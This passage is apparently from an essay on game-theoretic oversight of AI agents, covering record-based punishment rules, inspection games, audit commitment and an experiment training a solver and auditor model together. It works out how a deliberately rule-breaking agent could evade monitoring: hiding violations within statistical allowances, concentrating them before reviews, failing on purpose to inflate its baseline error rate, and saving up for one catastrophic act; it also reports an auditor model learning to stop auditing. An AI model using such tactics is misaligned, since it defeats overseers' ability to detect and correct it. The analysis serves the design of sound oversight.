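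Rubinstein then repeats the game without end. Both sides remember everything they have seen, and both care only about their average payoff in the long run. Society now follows a rule with two conditions. It punishes the individual on occasion *t* + 1 only if the offence happens on that occasion and offences also made up more than a share ε + *h* of the first *t* occasions. The allowance *h* shrinks as the record grows:

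*h* = √(2*k*ε(1 − ε) ln ln *t* / *t*),

where *k* is any number greater than 1. For 10,000 tasks, an ε of 5% and a *k* just above 1, *h* is 0.46%, or about 46 failures. An overseer using this rule would punish nothing while the record stood at 546 failures or fewer. Above that, it would punish every failure it found, whatever the cause, until the record recovered.

The allowance is this large because of the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random totals stray from their average. After *t* tasks, the number of honest errors has a standard deviation of √(*t*ε(1 − ε)). The chance that the total is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its expected value is only 5% at any one check, but someone who checks after every task will see this happen infinitely often. The largest excursions grow like √(2 ln ln *t*) standard deviations, which is 2.1 at 10,000 tasks and 2.3 at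 a million. With *k* above 1, the allowance stays slightly larger than these excursions, so an agent that always complies is punished only a finite number of times, and in the long run these punishments don't affect its average.

For an agent that offends, the proof uses the payoffs. The individual gets at most 4 when the offence happens and at most 3 when it doesn't, so he can average more than 3.05 only if offences happen on more than 5% of occasions. If his average stays above 3.05 by any fixed amount, his record eventually exceeds the shrinking allowance. Society then punishes him, which limits him to at most 3 on each occasion, and his average falls until the advantage is gone.

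The allowance has to shrink. If it stayed at one percentage point, the agent could commit enough violations to raise its failure rate to 5.5% and almost never be punished, which would mean 5,000 extra failures over a million tasks. With no allowance at all, an honest agent would be above the line about half the time, and society would punish it infinitely often. An honest agent would also be punished infinitely often if *k* were below 1. Rubinstein notes that an allowance may shrink more slowly than his, as long as it goes to zero, but a slower one lets the agent commit more violations without being punished.

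"Optimal" here refers only to the long-run average. Society's average is 3.95, the same as it would get if nobody ever offended deliberately and it never punished anyone, and no other policy can do better. But a finite number of events, however harmful, doesn't change a long-run average, and neither does an endless series of violations that become rare enough. Compliance is therefore only one of the agent's best responses. The theorem also doesn't limit how many times an honest agent gets punished early on. Under the formula, a single failure in the first few tasks counts as a bad record until about the seventh task.

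In the running example, a record could combine the low audit rate of strict liability with almost no burden on honest agents. The overseer penalises nothing until the record is bad, then penalises every failure it finds. From that point, an audit rate just above 5.3% is enough to make further violations unprofitable. Rubinstein's result extends to offences that society discovers only some of the time, and the overseer can apply it by counting failures among audited tasks only.

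### How many violations a record can hide

Suppose the overseer looks at the record once, after 10,000 audited tasks, and accepts a 5% chance of condemning an honest agent. It expects 500 honest errors with a standard deviation of about 22, so it sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations higher, at 536. An agent whose violations add 36 failures then has an even chance of escaping detection.

| Audited tasks | Expected honest errors | Standard deviation | Extra failures that escape half the time | As a share of tasks | Rubinstein's allowance |
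|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 4 | 4% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.9 | 11 | 1.1% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 36 | 0.36% | 46 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 69 | 113 | 0.11% | 152 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 218 | 358 | 0.04% | 499 |

The number of violations that can pass as honest errors grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so their share of the tasks shrinks as the record gets longer. This makes an agent that breaks rules steadily easier to detect over a long record. If the agent violates on 2% of tasks, the overseer needs to audit about 1,700 tasks to have a 95% chance of catching it. At 0.2%, the overseer needs about 145,000 for the same chance, because cutting the violation rate to a tenth multiplies the number of tasks by nearly a hundred. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) gives an example with simulated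 robots that come too close to each other in 45% of trials. The experiment had allotted 40 trials, but ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,942 on average.

These figures count only audited tasks. At an audit rate of 5.3%, an agent completes about 190,000 tasks before the overseer has audited 10,000. The 36 extra failures then correspond to about 720 violations, most of them in tasks that nobody audited.

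A single violation makes almost no difference to the record, raising the chance of crossing the line at 536 from 5% to about 5.5%. This hardly matters if the violation is a deleted bug test, but if it is a leaked password or a wiped production database, the overseer has to respond to the act itself while still uncertain about its cause. Rubinstein says the same of crimes such as murder, where the law has to choose between a possible miscarriage of justice and weaker deterrence. Judging agents on their records deters frequent small violations, but an agent that plans one catastrophic act can have an excellent record until then.

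The overseer could instead count only the failures that the attribution test classifies as violations. Over 10,000 audits of a complying agent, the test in the running example wrongly classifies about 50 failures this way, give or take 7. An agent can then commit about 29 violations before its chance of being caught reaches one half, compared with 38 if the overseer counts every failure. (It takes 38 violations to add 36 failures, because two of those tasks would have failed anyway.) This modest advantage disappears if the agent learns to disguise its violations. If the test's miss rate rises from 60% to 80%, the agent can commit about 59 violations before its chance of being caught reaches one half.

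Most overseers will want to check a record more than once. Statisticians have developed limits that keep the chance of ever condemning an honest agent below 5%, however often someone checks. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that no such limit can shrink faster than Rubinstein's rate of √(ln ln *t* / *t*). A limit that is tighter for very long records has to be looser for short ones, so the paper recommends a type that shrinks slightly more slowly but is tighter at practical lengths. When tuned for 10,000 tasks, this type allows about 66 extra failures at that length. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) extends both types to data that change over time or depend on earlier data, and makes the same recommendation.

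### Recovering from a bad record

Rubinstein's rule never resets an agent's record. Suppose an agent reaches 600 failures in 10,000 audited tasks and then complies perfectly. On average, its surplus of 100 failures stays the same while the allowance grows, and the allowance takes about 34,000 more audited tasks to reach 100. During those tasks, the overseer penalises about 1,700 honest errors.

An insurer that can't see how careful its customers are can judge them by their claims over time. In *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard* (1983), Rubinstein and Yaari have the insurer charge a low premium while a customer's average claim is no more than careful behaviour would produce, plus a shrinking margin, and a high premium otherwise. They point out that this punishment ends once the record is reasonable again, whereas in an earlier model by Roy Radner it continues until the game ends.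 *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies a modern version of that harsher approach. Players start punishing as soon as a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that another player is complying, so a false alarm can end an arrangement even when everyone was following it.

Rubinstein and Yaari also describe a rule that doesn't need the law of the iterated logarithm. The insurer judges only the record since the last punishment, and punishes again if a careful customer would be unlikely enough to produce such a record. After each punishment, the insurer demands stronger evidence by lowering the probability threshold. The thresholds shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, which again keeps a careful customer from being punished forever.

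All these results assume that the agent cares as much about the distant future as about the present. If an agent gives each task 99.9% of the weight of the one before, a penalty 10,000 tasks away counts for less than a hundredth of a percent of its size. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, observes that the strategies for players who don't discount the future don't seem to carry over to players who do. He proposes regular reviews instead. The principal counts the agent's successes over a fixed number of periods and compares them with a quota, which is the expected total minus a margin of error. The agent starts afresh after each review, but if it missed the quota, it goes through a penalty phase first. If both sides are patient enough, these reviews can bring the outcome as close to efficient as desired.

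Agents can have less reason to follow the rules near the end of a review period. Suppose an overseer reviews the record after every 1,000 audited tasks and allows 64 failures. An agent with only 30 failures after 900 tasks can expect about five more honest ones, so it has room for nearly 30 violations. An agent that already has 65 has failed the review and loses nothing more by breaking rules. Radner suggests rewarding agents that do better than the review requires, and making the penalty phase longer the further they fall short.

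An AI agent in training may have no future in this sense. If each task gets its own score and the overseer penalises failures only when the past record is bad, a violation scores +1 for as long as the record is good. Training makes violations more common until the record becomes bad, and then makes them rarer. The agent's violation rate would stay near the limit the overseer tolerates instead of falling to zero. A developer could score a whole batch of tasks together, but one violation among 10,000 tasks changes the chance of a batch penalty by only half a percentage point, which is a weak signal to learn from.

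### Missing nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have worked with cumulative records for decades. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) describe the basic calculation in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*. For a given period, the inspector adds what came in to the opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the closing stock. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF. Measurement errors alone can make it positive, so the inspector has to decide how large a MUF justifies an alarm.

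An operator who wants to divert material can take it all in one period or spread it over several. In the simplest version of the problem, timing doesn't matter, the operator fixes his plan at the start, and the diversion is worth nothing to him unless it reaches a critical amount. The inspector's equilibrium test, known as CUMUF, adds up the figures for all the periods and compares only the total with a threshold, ignoring the stock measurements in between. The operator spreads the diversion in the way that is hardest to detect. If there are two periods with equally precise measurements, he takes half in each.

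Adding the figures up works well because the stock at the end of one period is also the stock at the start of the next. If the inspector overestimates it, the first period's MUF comes out too low and the second's too high by the same amount, and the error disappears from the total. In the numerical examples that Avenhaus and Zamir solve, each period's figure has a standard deviation equal to the critical amount, so diverting half that amount in one period shifts the figure by only half a standard deviation. The total has a standard deviation of 0.89 times the critical amount, so the whole diversion shifts it by 1.1 standard deviations. An AI agent's honest errors on separate tasks only average out instead of cancelling like this, which is why a longer record improves the evidence so slowly.

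Waiting until the end is a problem when early detection matters. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore add a penalty for the inspector that grows with the amount taken in the first period, and let the operator stop halfway if the first figure looks bad. The inspector now sometimes raises the alarm after the first period. As early detection becomes more important, the operator takes a smaller share in the first period. In one set of examples, that share falls from 50% to 32%, while the chance of missing a diversion stays at about 60%.

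In the equilibrium Avenhaus and Zamir found for the two-period game, the operator never uses his option to stop. If he planned to stop whenever the first figure exceeded some level, an inspector who saw such a figure would know that waiting could tell him nothing more about a further diversion, so he would have no reason to delay an alarm. The inspector therefore raises the alarm at the same level at which the operator would want to stop, and the operator gets no chance to back out. Avenhaus and Zamir only conjecture that similar results hold for more than two periods.

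Stopping is much more attractive to an AI agent than to an operator, who gains nothing by stopping short of the critical amount. An agent that has deleted 40 tests keeps the gain from all 40. Under Rubinstein's rule, an agent that could see its own record could also wait to learn how many honest errors it had made, then commit as many violations as the rule still allowed. After 10,000 tasks it would have added about 46 failures on average, with hardly any risk. An overseer can make this harder by hiding the running total from the agent.

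### Copies and updates

A person builds up a record slowly, but thousands of copies of one AI model can work at the same time. The copies share the same trained parameters, so if one is disposed to break rules, the others probably are too. If 1,000 copies each complete ten audited tasks in a day, the overseer has a record of 10,000 tasks. If the overseer then gives rule-breaking a lower score in training, the change reaches every copy made from the new version.

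Copies that share parameters also share mistakes. If a confusing instruction appears in 100 tasks, every copy may misread it in the same way. Singh warns that correlated actions don't count as additional independent trials. Suppose the 10,000 tasks come in batches of 100 similar ones, and the correlation between failures in the same batch is 0.1. The variance in the number of failures is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large, and the record provides only as much information as about 920 independent tasks. The standard deviation rises from 22 to 72, and the number of extra failures that go undetected half the time rises from 36 to 118.

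Pooling can also hide a local problem. Suppose the 10,000 tasks come from ten customers with 1,000 each, and all 36 extra failures occur at one of them, perhaps because its instructions reward violations. An overseer has only an even chance of detecting this from the pooled record. That customer's own record should contain about 50 failures, and it contains 86, an excess of five standard deviations. But an overseer that tests the ten records separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. To bring this back to 5%, it has to allow each customer 18 extra failures instead of 11 before raising an alarm.

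Updates cause the opposite problem, because they cut one record into several. If the overseer starts a new record after every 10,000 audited tasks, the agent can hide 36 extra failures in each, or 180 over 50,000 tasks. In a single record of 50,000 tasks, it could hide about 80. Cutting a record into *n* equal parts multiplies the number of failures the agent can hide by the square root of *n*. Starting a new record after each update also gives a developer with a bad record another reason to release a slightly altered model under a new name.

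Carrying the old record over isn't obviously right either. If the developer retrained the model to stop the violations, the new version would start with a surplus produced by the old one and would need tens of thousands of tasks to erase it. How much of the old record should count probably depends on how much of the model changed, which outsiders usually can't tell.

Even without an update, past good behaviour may be weak evidence of future behaviour. Singh studies an attacker who can interfere with an AI system's inputs and waits until the system has passed its safety assessment. During the assessment, the system is indistinguishable from one that no one is attacking, so a stricter test can't solve the problem. Monitoring that continues after approval, with the power to withdraw it permanently, can keep the excess harm from growing faster than the square root of the number of trials, apart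 from logarithmic factors, much as in Rubinstein's policy. In a simulated banking task where the attacker knew how the monitor worked, live monitoring reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, though the system also completed fewer tasks.

### Estimating the honest error rate

Rubinstein assumes that everyone knows the accident rate. An AI agent's overseer has to estimate it, and there may be no single rate. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) observes that on hard enough research questions, many projects may reach the wrong answer even when the AI tries its hardest.

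Suppose an honest agent fails on 3% of routine tasks and 13% of hard ones. If 20% of its tasks are hard, its overall failure rate is 5%. If the share of hard tasks rises to 30%, the rate rises to 6%, which is 100 more failures per 10,000 tasks than the overseer expects, and the overseer would almost certainly judge the agent dishonest. If the share falls to 10%, an honest agent would fail only 400 times per 10,000 tasks, so a dishonest one can hide 100 more violations than before. The overseer can correct for this by calculating expected failures separately for each kind of task, provided it can judge difficulty without relying on the agent's results.

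The rate can also change while the model and the difficulty of its work stay the same. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists three changes that recur in the literature on monitoring deployed agents: drift in the agent's memory and the documents it retrieves, new versions of its tools, and shifts in its environment or workload. For example, a new version of a file-management tool might suddenly double the rate of accidental deletions.

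Small mistakes in the estimate matter more as the record grows. If the true rate is 5.2% and the overseer believes it is 5%, an honest agent's expected record crosses Rubinstein's allowance after about 57,000 audited tasks and stays above it. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model learned from data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so a test against that model alone is uninformative because it should raise an alarm in any case. The paper's remedy is to test against a range of models and raise an alarm only if none of them fits.

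This leaves the overseer with a range of plausible error rates, so it again needs the constant allowance that Rubinstein ruled out. An estimate from 1,000 tasks has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. To keep false alarms to 5%, the overseer has to allow for a rate about 1.1 points above its estimate, however long the later record becomes. Over a million tasks, more than 11,000 violations could go undetected within that allowance. A longer record doesn't help unless the overseer also improves its estimate of the honest error rate.

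Results on real data show how much sequential tests depend on such assumptions. *E-valuator* (2025) uses one to flag AI agents' runs that look likely to fail. It kept the share of successful runs flagged by mistake within the chosen limit on every dataset. A rival method, whose guarantee requires exact probabilities, stayed within the limit on a set of medical questions but not on two other sets, probably because it had to estimate those probabilities. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), one type of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tried, because the data didn't meet the detector's assumptions. The paper recommends running any such detector on clean data first and reporting how often it raises an alarm.

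Clean data are hard to get when the agent supplies them. If the overseer measures the error rate on ordinary work, and the agent already breaks rules on 2% of tasks, the measured rate is 6.9% and the violations become part of the baseline. This can happen without any planning by the agent. An agent that did plan ahead could fail on purpose while the overseer was measuring. Adding 100 failures to a baseline of 10,000 tasks would raise the estimated error rate by one percentage point and allow the agent 100 extra failures in every 10,000 tasks afterwards.

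An overseer can make it harder for an agent to inflate its error rate by measuring that rate on tasks where breaking the rules would gain the agent nothing, or by comparing the agent with other models of similar ability. But an agent that looks ahead may still gain from failing on tasks with no immediate reward, and models trained in similar ways may share the same habits. The overseer could also hold the agent to the lowest error rate it has ever achieved on comparable work. That would limit what the agent could gain from later failures, but it would also give the agent a reason never to do its best.

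## Announcing an audit policy and keeping to it

An audit rate of 12.7% deters violations in the running example as long as the overseer sticks to it. But once the agent complies, the 127 audits the overseer pays for in every 1,000 tasks find no violations. The overseer could save money by skipping them, and an agent that expects this has no reason to comply.

### An overseer that can't bind itself

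Suppose the overseer decides about each task separately, and the agent violates on a share *q* of tasks. Without an audit, the overseer loses *L* on every violation. With an audit, it pays *c*, still loses *L* on the violations that the attribution test clears, and pays *K* when the test blames a compliant agent. It is indifferent when

*qL* = *c* + *q*β*L* + (1 − *q*)α*K*,

which gives

*q* = (*c* + α*K*) / ((1 − β)*L* + α*K*) = 1.05/20.05 = 5.2%.

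The violation rate was 2% with perfect audits. Nearly all of the increase comes from missed violations, because auditing a violation now saves the overseer an average of 20 instead of 50. The rate would still be 5% without false alarms.

The agent is indifferent at an audit rate of 12.7%, as before. Over 1,000 tasks, the overseer makes 127 audits and the agent commits 52 violations. The audits cover about seven of them, and the test detects fewer than three of those seven. The overseer loses about 2,620 in total, or 2.6 per task, almost all from the 50 violations it doesn't catch.

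False alarms matter more when audits are cheap. Avenhaus studies a treaty inspector whose inspections cost nothing. Without false alarms, the state would comply as long as the inspector rarely missed a violation. Once false alarms are possible, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium, because an inspector who is sure that the state complies would rather skip the inspection than risk a false accusation. Setting *c* to 0 in the running example still gives a violation rate of 0.25%.

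### The paradox of penalties

As with perfect audits, the violation rate doesn't depend on the penalty *F*. If the overseer doubles the penalty from 20 to 40, the audit rate falls from 12.7% to 6.3%, and the agent still violates on 5.2% of tasks. The overseer runs half as many audits but also catches half as many violations, so its loss stays at 2.6 per task. George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989 and 1990, and it became known as the *paradox of penalties*.

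Becker argued that a government can save money by raising penalties and auditing less. The paradox doesn't contradict him, because his government chooses its audit rate and keeps to it, while the overseer here audits only when an audit is worth its cost. Such an overseer has to make audits more worthwhile to reduce violations. For example, if an audit cost 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate would fall to 2.7%.

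Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, ran a laboratory test of the prediction that higher punishment reduces inspections but leaves the crime rate unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues' summary of this and later experiments is that inspections do fall when punishment rises, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. People apparently react to what they themselves stand to lose, without fully working out how the inspectors will react. A model in training may do the same, since it learns from its own scores.

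*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which an authority pays to check whether someone has complied. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce non-compliance and that bonuses for compliance increase non-compliance. The second prediction makes sense if the inspector has to pay the bonus, because each inspection of a compliant person then costs more and the inspector has less reason to inspect. If the overseer in the running example pays 1 each time an audit clears the agent, the violation rate nearly doubles, to 10%. As we saw earlier, a bonus lowers the audit rate needed for deterrence, but an overseer that can't commit to an audit rate responds by auditing less.

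In the experiment, fines reduced non-compliance. Bonuses didn't make people work harder, according to a summary in the Nottingham School of Economics' *Bankers, beware*, and employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. But the results depend on the rules. In a second experiment by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, employers decided whether to punish or reward after seeing the outcome. Punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when employers could use them without inspecting.

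An overseer may also fail to carry out the penalty. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014) had participants judge suspected thieves on noisy evidence. Participants were less likely to punish when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain, and they cared far more about sparing the innocent than about catching the guilty. An overseer that announces a policy must therefore commit to the penalties as well as the audits. Committing to the penalties is hard because, if the agent complies on every task, every finding of a violation is wrong.

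### Inspector leadership

In 1966, Michael Maschler proposed that the inspector announce his probability of inspecting before the other side acts, and bind himself to it. This approach is called *inspector leadership*. Von Stengel illustrates it with a roulette wheel that decides in each period whether the inspector comes, with odds that anyone can verify. Only the inspector can lead this way, because the other side has a duty to comply and can hardly announce how often it will cheat.

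In the running example, the overseer announces an audit rate *p* and the agent picks its best response. If the agent violates on every task, the overseer loses an average of 31 on each audited task (1 for the audit, plus 50 with probability 0.6) and 50 on each unaudited task. If the agent complies, the overseer loses 1.05 per audit and nothing on unaudited tasks.

| Announced audit rate | Agent's best response | Overseer's loss per task |
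|---|---|---|
| 0% | violate | 50 |
| 5% | violate | 49.05 |
| 12% | violate | 47.72 |
| 13% | comply | 0.14 |
| 20% | comply | 0.21 |
| 100% | comply | 1.05 |

The overseer does best at the lowest audit rate that makes the agent comply. Its loss there is 0.13 per task, about a twentieth of the 2.6 it loses without commitment. The overseer audits 12.7% of tasks in both cases, so the entire reduction comes from the agent's compliance. The agent is no worse off, since it loses an average of 0.013 per task to false alarms, the same as its overall average loss without commitment.

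At an audit rate of exactly 12.7%, the agent is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that it would then do what suits the inspector, and noted that an inspector who doubted this could announce a slightly higher rate and do almost as well. Later authors turned this remark into a proof. If the agent sometimes violated at 12.7%, the overseer would prefer to announce a slightly higher rate, such as 12.8%. But 12.75% would be better still, and a rate even closer to 12.7% would be better than that, so there would be no best announcement and hence no equilibrium. The only equilibrium is therefore the one in which the agent complies when indifferent.

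An overseer shouldn't rely on this equilibrium result. At the point of indifference, a model that learns from scores isn't pushed toward more or fewer violations, so training would leave its violation rate wherever it happened to be. The table also shows that the overseer loses 0.01 per task by announcing an audit rate one percentage point too high, but more than 47 by announcing one slightly too low.

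Committing to the wrong audit rate can be much worse than not committing at all. Suppose the overseer believes that its test misses 60% of violations and commits to an audit rate of 13%, but the test really misses 70%. Deterring the agent would then require a rate of at least 16.9%, so the agent violates on every task and the overseer loses about 48 per task. An overseer free to change its rate would notice and start auditing more. A sensible overseer would therefore also announce a rule for raising the audit rate, for example when violations turn up more often than expected.

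Leadership also works less well when the overseer has a fixed number of audits. In Dresher's smallest game, which has two periods and one inspection, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/3. Suppose he loses 1 from an uncaught violation and 0.5 from a caught one, and the other side's penalty is as large as its gain. Without commitment, his expected loss is 2/3. If he commits to the same 1/3, the other side complies in the first period and violates in the second only if he has already used his inspection, so his expected loss is 1/3. Von Stengel proves more generally that, under commitment, the other side complies as long as any inspections are left and then violates as often as it can.

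Avenhaus describes a second kind of leadership, in which the inspector always inspects and announces how much evidence it takes to raise an alarm. A higher standard of proof causes fewer false alarms but lets more violations through. The inspector's best choice is the highest standard that still leaves the other side with no reason to cheat, and in equilibrium the other side complies.

An overseer could also announce the threshold for its attribution test and keep to it. Suppose it audits a fifth of all tasks, and the mean suspicion scores for violations and honest errors are one standard deviation apart. It then has to set a threshold that flags at least 4.8% of honest errors. If the threshold were any higher, the agent would do better by breaking the rules.

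Avenhaus mentions that arms control officials disliked how game theorists always assumed that a state might cheat on a treaty it had ratified. He answers that compliance is an equilibrium only if cheating would make the state worse off, and showing this requires working out what would happen if it cheated. An overseer can give the same answer to managers who ask why it still audits an agent that has never been caught.

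### What makes a policy credible

Committing to an audit policy is easiest during training, when a developer can write the audit rate into the code and leave it unchanged for the whole run. It is harder for a company that uses an agent every day and reviews its budget every quarter.

*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) illustrates the danger with Boeing's 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator had come to trust manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, which saved money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes then killed 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed the crashes largely on the regulator's lack of oversight.

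An overseer that cares about the future has some reason to keep its word. If it secretly stops auditing for 1,000 tasks, it saves 133. If the agent then finds out and never believes the overseer again, the overseer loses an extra 2.5 on every later task, so its savings are gone after 54 tasks. This loss occurs only if the agent finds out, and an agent without memory never notices a change. An agent that can see which of its tasks are audited would soon become suspicious if audits stopped, because a run of 23 tasks without an audit would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the overseer were keeping its word. A small cut is much harder to notice. If the overseer quietly goes from auditing 12.7% of tasks to 10%, which is too low to deter violations, the agent needs to watch about 420 tasks to have an even chance of detecting the change.

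*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models how such a reputation develops between a sender who can deceive and a receiver who can check. Everyone sees whether a check takes place, but deception stays hidden unless a check finds it. Each side thinks the other might be incorruptible, meaning a sender who is always honest or a receiver who always checks. A check that finds honesty improves the sender's reputation and can also improve the receiver's. A single skipped check proves that the receiver is not incorruptible.

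In equilibrium, the checker checks while the other side's reputation for honesty is low, and the other side deceives only while the checker's reputation for vigilance is low. Checks therefore become rarer as the record of honesty grows. In a simplified version, the other side is indifferent between honesty and deception when the chance of a check is (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. This chance is 11% when δ = 0.9 and 1% when δ = 0.99, so a patient agent needs very few checks. Lukyanov also shows that a fixed period of compulsory checks after a detected deception can replace ending the relationship.

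This model fits AI agents badly in two ways. Its vigilant checker checks every time, but an overseer that audits 12.7% of tasks skips most of them, so nobody can tell from one skipped audit whether it is keeping to its policy. The model's checks also become rarer as trust grows, which would help an agent that was waiting to commit one serious violation.

*Published randomisation* deals with the first problem. The overseer announces in advance that it will audit a task if a public random number falls below 0.127. The number is drawn after the agent has submitted its work, so the agent can't predict the audit. Afterwards, anyone can use the numbers to work out which tasks the overseer should have audited, and a missing audit report proves that it broke its word. This also answers Pollrich's point that outsiders can't normally tell whether someone is following a random policy. Von Stengel similarly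 suggests that treaties could specify an inspection frequency and a public randomisation device. Wagner and Knoepfle recommend public inspection records that others can verify, and having different people plan and carry out inspections.

Drawing cases for audit in public proves only that an audit took place. The overseer technically keeps its promise to audit even if the reviewer just glances at the log and concludes that the agent made an honest error. The records therefore need to show enough of the reviewer's work for someone else to check it.

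A fixed budget instead removes the temptation to save money by skipping audits. Suppose the overseer pays in advance for audits of 12.7% of all tasks and can't get a refund. The only remaining reason to skip an audit is the risk of a false alarm, and as calculated above, the violation rate in equilibrium is then 0.25%. The overseer loses about 0.25 per task, half from paying for audits and half from violations. That is twice the loss under full commitment but a tenth of the loss without commitment. The effect disappears if the overseer can use the auditors' time for something else, because skipping an audit then saves money again.

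The overseer can also hand the audits to someone with separate rewards. Economists have shown that this can restore commitment, as Agarwal and colleagues note in their survey, but it also gives the auditor and the agent a chance to collude. When the agent complies, an audit leads to a finding with probability 0.005, so an auditor paid only for finding violations would need a fee of 200 per finding to cover its costs, and every one of those findings would be false. It is safer to pay for each properly documented audit, whatever it finds, and to choose the tasks at random.

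### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues trained an AI auditor with its own rewards alongside the model it audits. In their game, the auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, pays a cost for each audit and pays a further cost for auditing a good answer. If we call these *r*, *c* and *k*, the share of good answers in equilibrium is

(*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *k*).

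This is the formula for the uncommitted overseer again, written for compliance instead of violations. The solver's penalty doesn't appear in it, so the paradox of penalties applies. The auditor's rewards do affect compliance. If *c* is 0.1 and *k* is 1, raising the reward for a catch from 1 to 10 raises the share of good answers from 45% to 90%.

A developer would most like the solver to give good answers while the auditor rarely audits. No fixed set of rewards can make this an equilibrium if the solver gains anything from bad answers, because without audits it would go back to them. In the mixed equilibrium, both sides are indifferent between their options, so nothing pulls them back after a disturbance. If bad answers become slightly more common, auditing earns more reward and the auditor learns to audit more. Bad answers then become rare, auditing is no longer worthwhile, and the auditor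 learns to stop auditing until the solver starts giving bad answers again.

If the test is noisy and the reward for a catch is large enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the auditor audits everything and the solver behaves well. Auditing everything gives up the savings that made partial auditing attractive.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the rewards change during training. Models adjust their behaviour gradually, so a controller that changes the rewards in time might keep them near the state the developer wants, even though it isn't an equilibrium. The controller picks from eight sets of rewards. Some encourage the solver to decline hard tasks, for instance, and others make the auditor more willing to raise an alarm. After each round, it measures how well the pair does on fresh tasks and becomes more likely to pick sets that have recently done well, while still trying the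 others. (The method is called Thompson sampling.)

The measure of success reflects the developer's priorities. A correct answer the auditor leaves alone scores 1, and a wrong answer the auditor catches scores 0.5. Declining to answer scores 0.1, a false alarm scores −0.3, and a wrong answer nobody catches scores −1.

The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined. The auditor then either wrote one test that the program should fail if it had a bug, or let the program pass. The researchers ran the programs against known tests to find out which were correct. In each of 80 rounds, the solver trained for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75. For comparison, the researchers also trained two pairs with fixed rewards and one solver on its own.

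They call a wrong program that the solver submits instead of declining a *hallucination*.

| Training method | Hallucinations on held-out tasks | Hallucinations on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% | 56.75% |
| Fixed rewards, default set | 59.8% | not reported |
| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% | well above 56.75% |

Before training, the hallucination rate on held-out tasks was 61.9%. Training with changing rewards cut hallucinations by 52% compared with the best of the other methods. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming contest problems, it cut them by 32% compared with fixed rewards for right and wrong answers.

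Much of this improvement came from declining more often. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, and it did worse than even the untrained model on the developer's measure. It still chose sensibly which problems to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer the ones it had declined, 99% of its programs were wrong, compared with 85% across all problems. A solver trained alone with a small reward for declining learned to decline all 400 problems, so it gave no wrong answers but solved nothing.

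With the default set of fixed rewards, the auditor wasn't bound to a policy, and by round 46 it let 99.7% of programs pass. Agarwal and colleagues use the theory to explain this, saying that the auditor had too little to gain from inspecting as the solver improved. This can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's answers on held-out tasks were still wrong at the end. The rewards themselves may be a simpler reason. The auditor lost nothing by letting a bad program pass, but it lost 2 points for a badly formed test and 1 for a false alarm, so doing nothing was the safe choice however many bugs there were. Whatever the cause, an overseer that looked only at the number of alarms would have thought the agent was nearly perfect.

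It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. The controller used each of the eight reward sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were almost identical. That is close to what random choice would produce, so the benefit may have come from varying the rewards, regardless of how they were chosen. A run with randomly chosen rewards would help to settle this. Each method had only one training run, so luck is hard to rule out.

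The experiment had no attribution problem, since running the code showed whether an answer was right. It supports the narrower claim that a learning auditor can stop auditing while there is still plenty to find. The random reviews in the monitor-and-judge scheme of Agarwal and colleagues guard against this, because both the monitor and the solver can lose points for a mistake found in review. The share of answers reviewed at random doesn't depend on what either model has learned, so it is a commitment in the sense of inspector leadership.

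### What to announce

An overseer can announce how often it audits, when it audits, or what it counts as a violation. Announcing the rate has the strongest case, because the benefit of committing to a rate before the agent acts depends on the agent knowing it. A model that learns only from its scores picks up the rate from the audits themselves, but one that reasons about its situation may need to be told. Experiments that tell a model the probability of an audit test whether announcing the rate works.

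Some overseers can't audit enough tasks to deter violations. If such an overseer announces that it audits only 5% of tasks, for example, the agent learns that it can expect to gain from breaking the rules. Keeping the rate secret would help if the agent overestimated it, but only until the agent learned that the rate was lower.

Announcing when audits will happen is usually a mistake when each task stands alone, for the same reason that a fixed schedule is. But Wagner and Knoepfle find a case in which predictable inspections are best. In their model, compliance is a lasting condition, like a machine being in good repair. The agent's effort makes good repair more likely, but the agent can't restore it at will, so neglect today will probably still be visible at the next inspection. The inspector can't commit to a policy in advance and has only her reputation for vigilance to rely on.

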